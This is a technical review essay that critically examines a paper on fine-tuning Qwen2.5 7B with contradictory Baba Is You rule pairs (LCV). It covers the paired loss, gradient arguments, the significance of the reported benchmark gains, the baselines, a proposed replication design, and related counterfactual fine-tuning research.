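### From capital cities to passable walls

Nearly all these experiments use short factual questions, and the answer usually appears in the prompt, where the model can copy it. In Baba Is You, the rule WALL IS PASS doesn't contain an answer such as RIGHT, so the model must infer what the rule means for the position on the board. Minder and colleagues found that both their fine-tuning and their switch worked less well when the context changed only one step of a problem. A model might copy the answer from a prompt that states (5 + 1) / 2 = 7, yet have trouble using 5 + 1 = 8 to calculate (5 + 1) / 2. Most rules in Baba Is You are more like the second case.

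*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tests a task somewhat closer to a game. Models predicted the next step in a long sequence of moves through a hidden network, shaped like either a grid or a ring. Patching late-layer activations from one prompt into another made the model favour steps that fit the first prompt's network, including steps that never appeared in the second prompt. Adding a single direction produced about 45 percent of the full difference between grid and ring predictions. A model can therefore hold a usable map learned from its context, but this task doesn't contradict what the model learned in pretraining, and the network doesn't change partway through.

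LCV would be convenient to study in the same way because its training pairs already consist of identical boards with opposite rules, as patching requires. The conflict also appears at an identifiable point, where the program LCV writes sets whether a wall blocks movement. Researchers could patch that point in both LCV and the version with ordinary fine-tuning to see whether LCV has a stronger signal from the rule or a weaker one from the prior. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* transplants parts of a fine-tuned model into the original, which could help identify the weights responsible for the gain. If transplanting only the attention weights carried over most of the gain, that would support the idea that training changed how the model uses the rule text.

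## How fine-tuning on contradictory rule pairs works

In LCV, short for Code-Grounded Vistas, the language model writes a transition program, Python code that takes a board and an action and returns the next board. A search algorithm, rather than the model, then chooses the moves by using the program to find a winning sequence. If the model reverts to its prior, the program will get the rules wrong, for example by keeping walls solid under WALL IS PASS, and the search can't correct the error.

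Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on pairs of contradictory rules so that it would write a correct program on the first attempt, without the repeated revisions that TheoryCoder needs.

### Building the pairs

The training data come from 45 hand-made scenarios, which the researchers varied by moving objects and recombining rules. The two examples in a pair share a map, and the correct output for each is a program. The program for WALL IS STOP keeps Baba in place when the next square contains a wall, while the one for WALL IS PASS moves Baba onto that square.

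The maps in a pair can't be identical if they show the word blocks, because one has STOP where the other has PASS. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they handle this.

The fine-tuning used about 600 paired samples and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The matrices were added to both the attention and the feed-forward layers. Training could therefore have changed how the model uses the rule text, what it associates with walls, or both.

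### Playing a level

At the start of a level, the model receives the map and the active rules, then writes a program with two functions. One computes the next board, and the other checks whether the player has won.

The search starts from the current board and uses the program to work out where each of the four moves leads. It continues from the most promising result, skips boards it has already reached, and gives up after exploring 2,000. A board normally looks more promising the closer the player's object is to the goal, measured as

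*h = |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|*

where the two pairs of coordinates are the positions of the object and the goal. If the level has no goal, or if a rule such as WALL IS STOP creates an obstacle, the search measures the distance to the nearest word block instead. This steers it towards changing the rules. Xu and colleagues describe the search as merely a "spatial accelerator", but this part of it is a useful hint for levels that require a rule change. A model that writes out its own moves has to come up with that idea unaided.

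Once a push changes the rules, the old program may be wrong, so the model writes another. This can happen in actual play or on boards the search is only considering. To save time, LCV stores each program with the rules it was written for and reuses it when those rules apply again. Reuse avoided about 85 percent of the rewrites. LCV took 8.4 seconds on average, compared with 65.2 for TheoryCoder.

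### The loss

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For each pair, LCV's loss is

*L = −log P(c⁺ | v, r⁺) − λ log P(c⁻ | v, r⁻)*

Here *v* is the map, *r⁺* is the familiar rule, *r⁻* is the contrary rule, and *c⁺* and *c⁻* are the correct programs for those two rules. *P* is the probability the model gives to the whole program. The weight λ is 2, so the contrary example counts twice as much as the familiar one.

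Each term is an ordinary fine-tuning loss. With λ = 1, the formula is ordinary fine-tuning on the two examples, and λ = 2 has much the same effect as including every contrary example twice. Neither term includes the probability of the wrong program. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is a joint likelihood, but call it an "implicit contrastive mechanism" because the two programs contradict each other while the map stays the same.

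Their further argument, that ordinary fine-tuning fails because it doesn't penalise reliance on priors, is true only if all the rules in the training data are familiar. When the data include contrary rules, ordinary fine-tuning heavily penalises reliance on priors, as a small example shows.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose the model has a single decision to make, which is whether the program should treat walls as solid. Let P(stop) be the probability that it does, and let the log-odds be

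*log [P(stop) / (1 − P(stop))] = a + b·r*

where *r* is +1 under WALL IS STOP and −1 under WALL IS PASS. The parameter *a* is the prior, which favours solid walls whatever the rule. The parameter *b* measures how much the stated rule affects the decision. A model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0 ignores the rule and gives solid walls a probability of 0.953 in both cases.

Training moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss. The table gives the size and direction of that push at the start of training. The familiar example pushes both parameters up by 1 − P(stop), or 0.047. The contrary example pushes *b* up and *a* down by P(stop), or 0.953.

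| Training examples | Push on *a* (prior) | Push on *b* (rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Familiar and contrary, equal weight | −0.91 | +1.00 |
| Familiar and contrary, λ = 2 | −1.86 | +1.95 |

The model learns little from the familiar example because it already answers correctly without using the rule. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses a related problem in networks trained from scratch. When one feature is enough to classify the examples, the loss becomes so small that the network hardly learns other useful features. In the Baba example, the prior corresponds to that one feature.

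More training on familiar examples wouldn't help, because it raises *a* and *b* by equal amounts and so leaves the log-odds under WALL IS PASS, which are *a* − *b*, at 3. Adding the contrary example makes the update to *b* about 21 times as large, even with equal weights. The weight of 2 then almost doubles that update, but a longer training run or a larger step could do the same. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from including contrary rules rather than from the extra weight.

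Placing the two examples side by side does not change these figures, because the push from a pair is the sum of the pushes from its members. Pairing can help by removing accidental correlations between maps and rules, as in older work on counterfactually augmented data. If every training map with a long column of walls happened to have WALL IS STOP, the model could learn to look for the column and ignore the rule. When each map appears with both rules, the model cannot infer the right program from the map alone. Assigning rules to maps at random would work nearly as well in a large enough dataset.

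### Does the prior cancel out?

Xu and colleagues argue that "gradients relying solely on visual priors oscillate and cancel", and that this forces the model to attend only to the rule. In the example, the pushes on *a* are far from cancelling at first. The familiar example contributes +0.05 and the weighted contrary example −1.91, so training starts by lowering the prior.

If *b* stayed at 0, *a* would keep falling until the two pushes balanced. That happens when

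*1 − P(stop) = λ P(stop)*, so *P(stop) = 1 / (1 + λ)*

With λ = 1, the model would end up undecided at ½. With λ = 2, the chosen weight, it would settle at ⅓, favouring passable walls by two to one even under WALL IS STOP. This replaces the old bias with a weaker one in the opposite direction.

This change alone would reduce the loss from 6.15 to 1.91, but the model has to use the rule to reduce it further. At that point, the push on *b* is still 1.33. The cancellation argument is correct that paired data leave a substantial loss that no fixed belief about walls can remove.

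But the model can learn the contrary answer without discarding its prior or attending only to the rule. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 6, the prior is as strong as it was at the start, yet the probability of solid walls under WALL IS PASS is only 0.047. In the example, training with λ = 2 weakens the prior and strengthens the rule's influence. By the time the model is 95 percent sure of the contrary answer, *a* has fallen to about 0.2 and *b* has risen to about 3.2. These values assume that the two parameters learn equally fast, which may not hold in LCV.

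The argument also depends on the prior coming from the map, where the sight of a wall suggests an obstacle. But these models read characters instead of pictures, and the rule itself contains the word WALL. The association with STOP could come from that word, so keeping the map fixed wouldn't isolate the prior.

### How long the weight matters

With very small training steps, the model in the example reaches 95 percent confidence on the contrary rule in half the time with λ = 2 as with λ = 1. Given enough time, it learns the right answer under both rules with either setting. Doubling the weight leaves *a* about 0.35 lower, which matters less as *b* grows.

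Larger networks show a similar pattern. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers in which one class counted up to 256 times as much as the other. The weighting had a strong effect early on, but after many passes through the data it had no clear relation to the networks' predictions. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. A penalty on large parameters preserved some of the effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) gives a theoretical reason: when a model can fit all its training examples, weighting affects how fast it reaches a solution but not which one.

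LCV's model can fit both members of each pair, because the rule in the prompt determines which program is correct. The weight of 2 should therefore matter mainly if training stops early. Xu and colleagues list 20 passes through the data in one appendix and 5 in another, and report no results for other values of λ. Byrd and Lipton trained their main image classifiers for 1,000 passes, so LCV's training may well have stopped while the weight still had some effect.

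### Losses that penalise a wrong answer

Explicitly contrastive losses include the wrong answer in the formula. One of the best known is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for learning from speech, images, text and simulated environments:

*L = −log [ f(x⁺, k) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, k) ]*

The model gets a context *k* and several candidates *xⱼ*, only one of which, *x⁺*, matches the context. The function *f* gives each candidate a positive score. The loss falls when the matching candidate's score rises or when any other candidate's score falls. For Baba, the context could be a board with WALL IS PASS, and the candidates could be a program that lets Baba walk through walls and one that doesn't.

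If those two programs were the only possible outputs and *f* were their probability, the scores would add up to 1, so InfoNCE would equal the ordinary loss. Raising one program's probability would lower the other's. The paired loss is implicitly contrastive in this sense, but so is all ordinary fine-tuning. Even with many possible outputs, ordinary fine-tuning pushes down hardest on the wrong token with the highest probability.

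*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds an InfoNCE-type contrastive loss to ordinary fine-tuning. The loss trains a model to have similar internal states for two wordings of the same instruction, and different ones when the instruction comes with another input and answer. This improved accuracy by an average of 2.5 percent over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. A version for LCV could push apart the internal states for WALL IS STOP and WALL IS PASS on the same map.

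Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses a preferred output and a rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it to train models on human judgements:

*L = −log σ( β log [P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)] )*

Here *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* the preferred output and *y⁻* the rejected one. *P₀* is the probability under the model before this training, β controls how closely the model stays to that original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model favors the rejected output more than it did before training.

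LCV's data would suit DPO as is, because the correct program for each rule is the wrong program for the other. In the two-parameter example, DPO on both members of the pair would push *a* up and down by equal amounts, so the prior would stay at 3 while *b* grew until it outweighed the prior. DPO would come closer to the cancellation that Xu and colleagues describe than their own loss does, although it would leave the prior intact.

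DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so the loss can fall while both outputs become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a drop in the preferred output's probability likelihood displacement, and finds that the lost probability sometimes goes to outputs with the opposite meaning. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a case where the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.9 and that of the rejected answers by 26.4. If this happened to LCV, the model might stop writing programs with solid walls and start writing programs that don't run. The paired loss protects better against this because it directly rewards the probability of the correct program.

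Still, explicitly penalizing answers that follow the prior may help when the prior is strong. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, gave models passages with false facts, such as that the footballer Bobby Moore was American, and asked questions about them. They used DPO to train the models to prefer answers that followed the passage over answers that matched the real world. On the simplest questions, Qwen2 7B followed the passage 24.0 percent of the time before training, 24.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and 74.3 percent after DPO. Three other models showed the same pattern, gaining at most 1.7 points from ordinary fine-tuning.

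Those gains are surprisingly small. Every training example contradicted the prior, so ordinary fine-tuning should have pushed strongly against it, as in the second row of the table above. Ordinary fine-tuning may have been run too briefly or with too low a learning rate, in which case the comparison exaggerates the value of the penalty. The preferred answer always followed the passage, so the models never had to learn when to answer from their own knowledge instead.

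### What the sample program suggests

Xu and colleagues print a sample of LCV's code in an appendix, but it looks more like a template than a finished program. It begins with empty lists for the objects that have each property, such as STOP, PUSH and MELT. Another line contains an unfilled placeholder for a list. Some brackets are doubled, as Python requires in a text template, and the code would crash if run as printed.

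This suggests that the researchers generated the correct programs from a template, so that mainly the lists changed with the rules. Their system diagram includes a "Canonical Code Generator", which fits this reading, but they don't confirm it. Something else seems to vary too, because LCV's programs averaged about 800 tokens on familiar levels and 1,160 on contradictory ones, a much bigger difference than a few list entries would make.

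If the inference is right, the programs for WALL IS STOP and WALL IS PASS may differ only in whether the STOP list includes the wall. Nearly all the remaining code is a game engine that works under any rules. Both ordinary and paired fine-tuning would teach the model to reproduce that engine, which would help on every level.

The part that depends on the rules would then be close to copying. For every rule of the form X IS STOP, the model adds X to the STOP list. PASS has no list in the sample because, in this game, an object without STOP is already passable. The model could therefore handle WALL IS PASS correctly by leaving the wall off the STOP list, without having learned what PASS means. It could also handle WALL IS MELT, a new combination in the researchers' tests, by adding the wall to an existing list. A property missing from the template would be a harder test because the model would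 have to write new code for it.

A model that has learned to fill in these lists may still revert to its prior when it has to choose a move directly. Xu and colleagues could check this by giving the fine-tuned model the plain-language prompts they used for the adaptation score, but they don't report doing so.

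## The direct comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues compared two versions of LCV. Both start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write a transition program for each level and pass it to the same search algorithm. One version had ordinary fine-tuning, and the other had paired counterfactual fine-tuning with the loss that counts contrary examples twice. The paper gives only percentages, but the number of levels in each tier is enough to work out the counts.

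| Training | Tier 1 (familiar) | Tier 2 (contradictory) | Tier 3 (changing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% (40 of 45) | 60.0% (27 of 45) | 48.0% (24 of 50) |
| Paired | 93.3% (42 of 45) | 75.6% (34 of 45) | 62.0% (31 of 50) |
| Difference | 4.4 points (2 levels) | 15.6 points (7 levels) | 14.0 points (7 levels) |

The paired version did better in every tier, and its lead was larger in tiers 2 and 3. Xu and colleagues argue that both versions learn well when walls behave as expected, but that the ordinary one keeps associating walls with blocking even when the rules change what walls do. They therefore see these larger gains as evidence of better inhibitory control.

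A higher score alone wouldn't show that paired training reduces prior-reversion, because a model that wrote fewer faulty programs would also win more levels. Paired training would have to help more when there is a prior to override than when there isn't.

### Could the differences be due to chance?

Xu and colleagues write that the gap "widens significantly" in tiers 2 and 3, but they report no test of it. The calculations below are not theirs and use only the published scores. They treat the two versions' results as independent samples and divide each difference by its standard error to get *z*. For tier 2,

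*z = (0.756 − 0.600) / √(0.756 × 0.244 / 45 + 0.600 × 0.400 / 45) = 0.156 / 0.097 = 1.6*

By convention, a difference counts as significant when *z* is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | *z* | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.7 | −7 to 16 |
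| Tier 2 | 15.6 | 9.7 | 1.6 | −3 to 35 |
| Tier 3 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 1.4 | −5 to 33 |
| Tiers 2 and 3 together | 14.7 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 1 to 28 |
| Tier 2 gain minus tier 1 gain | 11.1 | 11.4 | 1.0 | −11 to 33 |

The difference isn't significant in tier 2 or tier 3 alone. With the two tiers combined, it just passes the threshold on the *z* test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation behind that test when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the approximation, gives *p* values of 0.18 for tier 2, 0.23 for tier 3 and 0.053 for the two combined, so none is significant at the 0.05 level. Paired training probably helped, but seven levels per tier is weak evidence.

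The evidence that paired training helped more under contradictory rules is weaker still. The extra gain was 11 points, with a standard error of about the same size, so the scores are compatible with paired training helping anywhere from 11 points less to 33 points more in tier 2 than in tier 1.

Gains in percentage points are also hard to compare across tiers, because the ordinary version failed only five levels in tier 1. Even a perfect score there would have been a gain of just 11.1 points, less than the gain in tier 2. The percentage reduction in failures avoids this limit. Paired training cut failures from 5 to 3 in tier 1 (40 percent), from 18 to 11 in tier 2 (39 percent) and from 26 to 19 in tier 3 (27 percent). The odds of solving a level rose by a factor of 1.8 in tier 1, 2.1 in tier 2 and 1.8 in tier 3. By either measure, paired training helped about as much with familiar rules as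 with contradictory ones, which is what we would expect if it made the programs more reliable in general.

### What level-by-level results would add

If both versions played the same levels, a better test is available. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates this with exams, where a 10-point gap between two students means more if they answered the same questions than if they took exams from different years.

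McNemar's test uses only the levels that one version solved and the other failed, and compares how many of these each version solved. In tier 2 the paired version solved seven more levels, but many different splits of the levels only one version solved would produce that difference.

| Solved only by the paired version | Solved only by the ordinary version | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
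| 10 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 18 | 11 | 0.26 |

The published scores are consistent with every row, so the tier 2 result alone could be statistically significant or far from significant. Two similar models usually fail many of the same levels, which makes the upper rows more plausible than the last. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard typically needed less than half as many questions when the test compared the models question by question. Xu and colleagues publish only totals, so nobody else can run this test on LCV.

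The result may also be less certain than the table of *z* values suggests because some test levels may be variations on the same scenario. BabaBench started from 45 hand-made scenarios. A version that misunderstands a rule in one variation will probably misunderstand it in the others, so 45 levels may provide less information than 45 unrelated ones would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends adjusting the standard error when questions come in related groups. When Kotawala grouped the questions in another benchmark by subject, the number of pairs of neighbouring ranks that the data couldn't reliably separate rose from four of nine to six.

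Fine-tuning results also vary from run to run, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the added matrices are random. Xu and colleagues don't mention repeating the training, so each row of scores probably comes from one trained model. If repeated runs of the same method typically differed from their average by 5 points, the *z* value for tiers 2 and 3 together would fall from 2.1 to about 1.5. Adding test levels wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because it would only measure the same two models more precisely.

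### Most of the improvement came without pairing

The model with ordinary fine-tuning already performed far better than the original model. The first row below shows the original, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Xu and colleagues prompted to write code without any fine-tuning.

| System | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted for code | 6 of 45 | 5 of 45 | 2 of 50 |
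| LCV, ordinary fine-tuning | 40 of 45 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 50 |
| LCV, paired fine-tuning | 42 of 45 | 34 of 45 | 31 of 50 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and the search algorithm together accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement in both tier 2 and tier 3. In tier 2, they added 22 levels, and paired training added another 7.

Xu and colleagues use a different baseline, prompting alone, to estimate the effect of fine-tuning. They say prompting reaches 71.1 percent in tier 1 (familiar) and 31.1 percent in tier 2 (contradictory), so ordinary fine-tuning adds 18 and 29 points respectively. They conclude that fine-tuning's "primary contribution is inhibitory control rather than general spatial planning". But those prompting scores come from Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model from another company.

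The pattern reverses with the same base model, where ordinary fine-tuning and search added 76 points in tier 1 and 49 in tier 2. The gain was largest on levels with no prior to override, so the training seems mainly to have taught a small model to write a working simulation of the game.

Even the comparison with the same base model changes several things at once. Xu and colleagues define the prompted condition as writing a script that solves the level directly, without modelling how the board changes. Their sample prompt, however, asks for a function that computes the next board and another that checks for a win. If the definition is accurate, the untrained model had a different task and no search algorithm. The paper lacks a simple baseline in which the untrained Qwen model writes a transition program for LCV's search algorithm. That baseline would show how many of the 22 added levels are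 due to search and how many to fine-tuning.

TheoryCoder, in which GPT-4o writes and revises a program, solved 24 levels in tier 2 and 26 in tier 3. The ordinary version of LCV, a small fine-tuned model, did about as well without any revision, solving 27 and 24. Only the paired version clearly did better than TheoryCoder, solving 34 and 31.

### What did the ordinary version learn from?

The comparison is hard to interpret mainly because Xu and colleagues don't describe the data used for ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows what the seven-level difference in tier 2 would measure in three plausible cases.

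| Training data for the ordinary version | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Familiar rules only | The value of adding contrary examples, which may also mean having more examples |
| Familiar and contrary rules on different maps | The value of using the same map for both, together with the double weight |
| The same pairs as the paired version | The value of the double weight |

Xu and colleagues' account of why ordinary fine-tuning fails works only in the first case, as the two-parameter example showed.

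A related experiment makes that case less likely. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) showed vision-language models finished boards from four games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and asked them to name the winner or loser. The prompt gave either the usual rule or its inverse, under which, for example, three in a row loses at tic-tac-toe. Across 14 models, accuracy on the same boards averaged 67.1 percent with the usual rules and 52.5 percent with the inverse ones.

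The accuracy gap between the usual and inverse rules nearly vanished when the prompt replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented words KAP and POM. Accuracy was 65.4 percent under the usual rules and 63.1 percent under the inverse ones. Most of the gap returned when the prompt explained that KAP meant a favourable outcome. This suggests that the familiar meaning of winning caused much of the difficulty. The test is similar to the DAX check proposed for walls.

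Alam then trained models on the usual rule, the inverse rule or both. Training on one rule improved performance under that rule and worsened it under the opposite one. Training on both improved performance more broadly. Both results held for ordinary fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers.

If LCV behaved similarly, training on familiar rules alone should have hurt its performance in tier 2. Instead, the ordinary version solved 27 tier 2 levels, compared with 5 for the untrained model, so the ordinary version may have seen contrary rules during training. This evidence is weak, because LCV also gained a search algorithm, and writing a program is a different task from naming a winner. Search can also win some levels with a faulty program, for example by finding a route through a gap in a wall that the program wrongly treats as solid.

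The amount of data is also unclear. "Approximately 600 paired training samples" could mean 600 pairs (1,200 examples) or 300 pairs (600 examples). If ordinary fine-tuning used only one member of each pair, it used half as many examples.

### Training length and unsorted errors

Of the two appendices that disagree about the number of training passes, one reports about 10 GPU-hours on four graphics cards for 20 passes, and the other reports about 30 minutes on one machine for 5. The shorter time fits the smaller number of passes, so the appendices may describe two separate training runs rather than differ because of a typing error. Xu and colleagues don't say which run produced the scores, or whether both versions trained for the same length of time. These details affect how much the double weight could have contributed.

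The ordinary version lost 18 levels in tier 2, and the paper doesn't separate these failures by cause. Some of the programs may have kept walls solid, others may have crashed or mishandled a push, and in some levels the search may have reached its limit of 2,000 boards. Xu and colleagues attribute the ordinary version's weakness to programs that still treat walls as obstacles, but they don't report how many programs did so. Anyone with the programs could check, because LCV's code, unlike a prompted model's list of moves, specifies how walls behave.

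Another appendix shows the value the model assigns to each square on three example boards. Xu and colleagues say that LCV, unlike the baselines, correctly assigns a high value to touching a wall when WALL IS YOU. They don't explain how they obtained these values from a model that writes programs, or show the ordinary version's values for comparison.

### New maps and new rules

Xu and colleagues also tested the paired version on 30 new map layouts and on three rules absent from its training: WATER IS PUSH, ROCK IS DEFEAT and WALL IS MELT. An object with DEFEAT destroys the player's character on contact. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

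| System | BabaBench, all tiers | New maps | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCV, paired fine-tuning | 76.4 | 74.3 | 72.4 |
| LCV, ordinary fine-tuning | 65.0 | not reported | not reported |
| TheoryCoder | 55.7 | 53.7 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.1 | 53.4 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.9 | 42.6 | 39.6 |

The BabaBench column combines the three tiers. Ordinary fine-tuning won 91 of the 140 levels, which gives 65.0 percent. The other figures are from the paper.

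The small drops suggest that LCV didn't just memorise whole maps. But they don't show that pairing was responsible, because neither new test includes the ordinary version. Comparing the two methods on these tests would have been especially useful, because if the ordinary version had learned to associate particular layouts with particular programs, its performance should have dropped more on new maps than the paired version's did.

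Xu and colleagues report that the drop on new maps was not statistically significant and conclude that LCV is robust to changes of layout. With few tests, though, even a large drop could fail to reach significance. If the 30 layouts counted as 30 independent tests, the drop would have to be about 17 points to be significant. Xu and colleagues don't report the actual number of tests, but it can't be 30, because 74.28 percent of 30 isn't a whole number.

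The three new rules are also a fairly mild test, because the sample program already has a list for each of their properties. All the systems scored 3 to 5 points lower than on BabaBench, which suggests that the new rules weren't much harder for any of them.

Some maps in the main BabaBench test may also have appeared in training. Xu and colleagues say the test follows the same distribution as the training data, and they describe only the new maps as unseen in training. Any overlap could have raised both versions' scores, and it might have helped the paired-training version more because that version saw each map with two sets of rules.

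### Speed

LCV was faster than TheoryCoder, and it also took less time per level than Qwen2.5 72B (42.5 seconds) and Gemini 3 Pro (35.0 seconds). The times aren't strictly comparable, because Xu and colleagues ran LCV on their own machine and used Gemini and GPT-4o over the internet. They also used software optimisations that made LCV's code generation 4.6 times as fast in a separate measurement on a different graphics card.

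Pairing probably has little effect on speed per program, although Xu and colleagues report only one timing for LCV. Both versions write one program without first reasoning at length, and their programs are about equally long, averaging 1,250 tokens in tier 2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1,160 after paired training.

LCV saves about 57 seconds per level compared with TheoryCoder. At that rate, it makes up for 30 minutes of training after about 32 levels, and for the longer run of two and a half hours after about 160. These figures leave out the work of making the scenarios and their correct programs, which Xu and colleagues don't estimate. They acknowledge that contradictory pairs could take a lot of work to collect outside puzzle games, because a program can't generate them automatically there.

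### Code and replications

The paper says all its code and benchmark data are available under the MIT License. But in June 2026, Xu and colleagues' project page showed only the title and author list, and the paper's entry on the senior author's website had the abstract but no link to code or data. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the comparison.

A new team could start with Baba Is Harbor, an open-source repository that runs the game through a text interface, using levels and logic Quesma extracted from the original. The team would still need to write BabaBench-style levels and training pairs.

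### An experiment that would separate the causes

A replication could separate the effects of contrary examples, pairing and the double weight by training five versions of the same model.

| Version | Contrary rules in training | Both kinds of rule on each map | Weight on contrary examples (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | no | no | none |
| Mixed | yes | no | 1 |
| Mixed, weighted | yes | no | 2 |
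| Paired | yes | yes | 1 |
| Paired, weighted | yes | yes | 2 |

All five should learn from the same number of examples and maps. For instance, each of 600 maps could appear twice. In the paired versions, each map would appear once with a familiar rule and once with its opposite. In the mixed versions, half the maps would appear with two different familiar rules and the other half with two different contrary ones. Shuffling the order of complete pairs wouldn't remove the pairing, because the model would still see every map with both kinds of rule.

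Comparing Familiar with Mixed would show how much contrary examples help, and comparing Mixed with Paired would show how much the shared maps add. Comparing each weighted version with its unweighted counterpart would show the effect of λ. The two-parameter example suggests that contrary examples should provide most of the benefit. If Mixed did as well as Paired, researchers could use any contrary examples they found, without constructing an opposite case for each one.

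Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. Five runs of each would make 25 in total. At 10 GPU-hours per run, they would take about 63 hours on the four graphics cards that Xu and colleagues used.

The test also needs more levels. The number required for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference δ is roughly

*N = (2.8 σ / δ)²*

Kotawala uses this formula for matched tests, where σ is the standard deviation of the level-by-level differences. Treating the two versions' results as independent gives a cautious estimate of σ. With that estimate, detecting a true gap of 15.6 points in tier 2 would take about 140 levels. Showing that the gain is 11 points larger in tier 2 than in tier 1 would take about 370 levels in each tier. Matched levels could reduce both numbers considerably, but differences between training runs would call for more runs.

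The researchers should test the programs as well as count wins. They could place Baba beside a wall under WALL IS PASS, run the program for one press of RIGHT, and compare the result with the real game. If Baba stays put in the program, they could rename the wall "dax", so that the rule reads DAX IS PASS, and generate the program again, changing nothing else. If Baba now moves, the name "wall" probably caused the error. If the program crashes or moves the wrong object, they should count that failure separately.

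## Fine-tuning on counterfactual examples outside games

LCV won only seven more levels in each of the harder tiers with paired training than with ordinary fine-tuning, too few to show whether training on contrary rules reduces prior-reversion. Studies of question answering have tested the same idea on far more examples. Researchers fine-tune a model on premises or passages that contradict well-known facts, then check whether it follows new ones that also contradict such facts.

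### Changing one fact and keeping the rest

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Khurram Yamin, Gaurav Ghosal and Bryan Wilder, tests whether fine-tuning can teach a model to override one stored fact while still using another. For example, to work out that the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy if Paris were in Italy, a model has to override the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

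The researchers first gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about causes, each with a premise that one event causes another. Some premises repeated common knowledge (excessive rain causes flooding), and others added something new (excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables). A third group contradicted common knowledge. For example, if excessive rain causes deserts to expand, does it promote cactus growth? The expected answer is yes. In the last group, the premise was unrelated to the question.

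They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with worked reasoning. When the premise added something new, accuracy rose from 60–75 percent to about 90 percent. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, all the models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and fine-tuning helped only slightly.

Models that always reverted to their priors would score near zero on questions where the prior gives the wrong answer, so a score near 50 percent doesn't indicate consistent reversion. Yamin and colleagues describe answers that switched between the premise and stored knowledge. The questions may have caused some of this switching. A model could accept that rain expands deserts without concluding that more rain is good for cacti, and the direct prompt included an invitation to "extrapolate beyond the given context".

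The amount of training was also small, about 39,000 tokens in all. The study used only ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show whether a contrastive loss would have worked better.

### A model that copied the premise

To rule out effects of a commercial model's earlier training, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts. Every entity and relation had its own token, with no outside associations. Pretraining continued until the models could combine two stored facts they had never seen together. Fine-tuning then used equal numbers of three types of counterfactual question about a fifth of the entities. The table shows each type with real places instead of invented tokens.

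| What the premise changes | Question | Correct answer | Answer if the model copies the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first fact needed | If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | Spain |
| The second fact needed | If Paris were in Italy, where would the Eiffel Tower be? | Italy | Italy |
| Neither fact | If New York were in Canada, where would the Eiffel Tower be? | France | Canada |

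The model first learned to repeat the entity named in the premise, which gave it high accuracy on the second type. That type should be harder than the first, because the model has to recall that the tower is in Paris before it can tell that the premise matters. With further training, accuracy rose on the first type and fell on the second. The model never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though such questions made up a third of its training. A model could therefore score well by copying if the test contained only questions like the one about Paris and Italy.

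Yamin and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on counterfactuals can damage stored knowledge, but their evidence is indirect. When the premise is irrelevant, the small model has to ignore it and combine two stored facts. A low score could therefore mean that the facts were lost, or that they remain but the premise interferes with their use. Asking the same questions without a premise would distinguish these explanations.

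When they fine-tuned the same model to write out the intermediate step of an ordinary factual question, it reached 100 percent on test questions, which showed that fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause. Among the larger models, Llama 3.1 8B got worse at ignoring irrelevant premises after fine-tuning on counterfactuals, while GPT-4o got better.

When the researchers mixed the counterfactual questions into pretraining, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, even on the question type where the model did worst. A special token marking the counterfactual questions sped up learning, but the model reached high accuracy without it. The researchers say this mixture can harm performance on factual tasks, but they give no figure.

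A small transformer can therefore learn to override facts selectively. Pretraining may have worked better because the model kept training on ordinary facts alongside the counterfactual ones. If so, adding ordinary facts to the fine-tuning data might also work, and would require much less compute than repeating pretraining.

### Following the context can peak early

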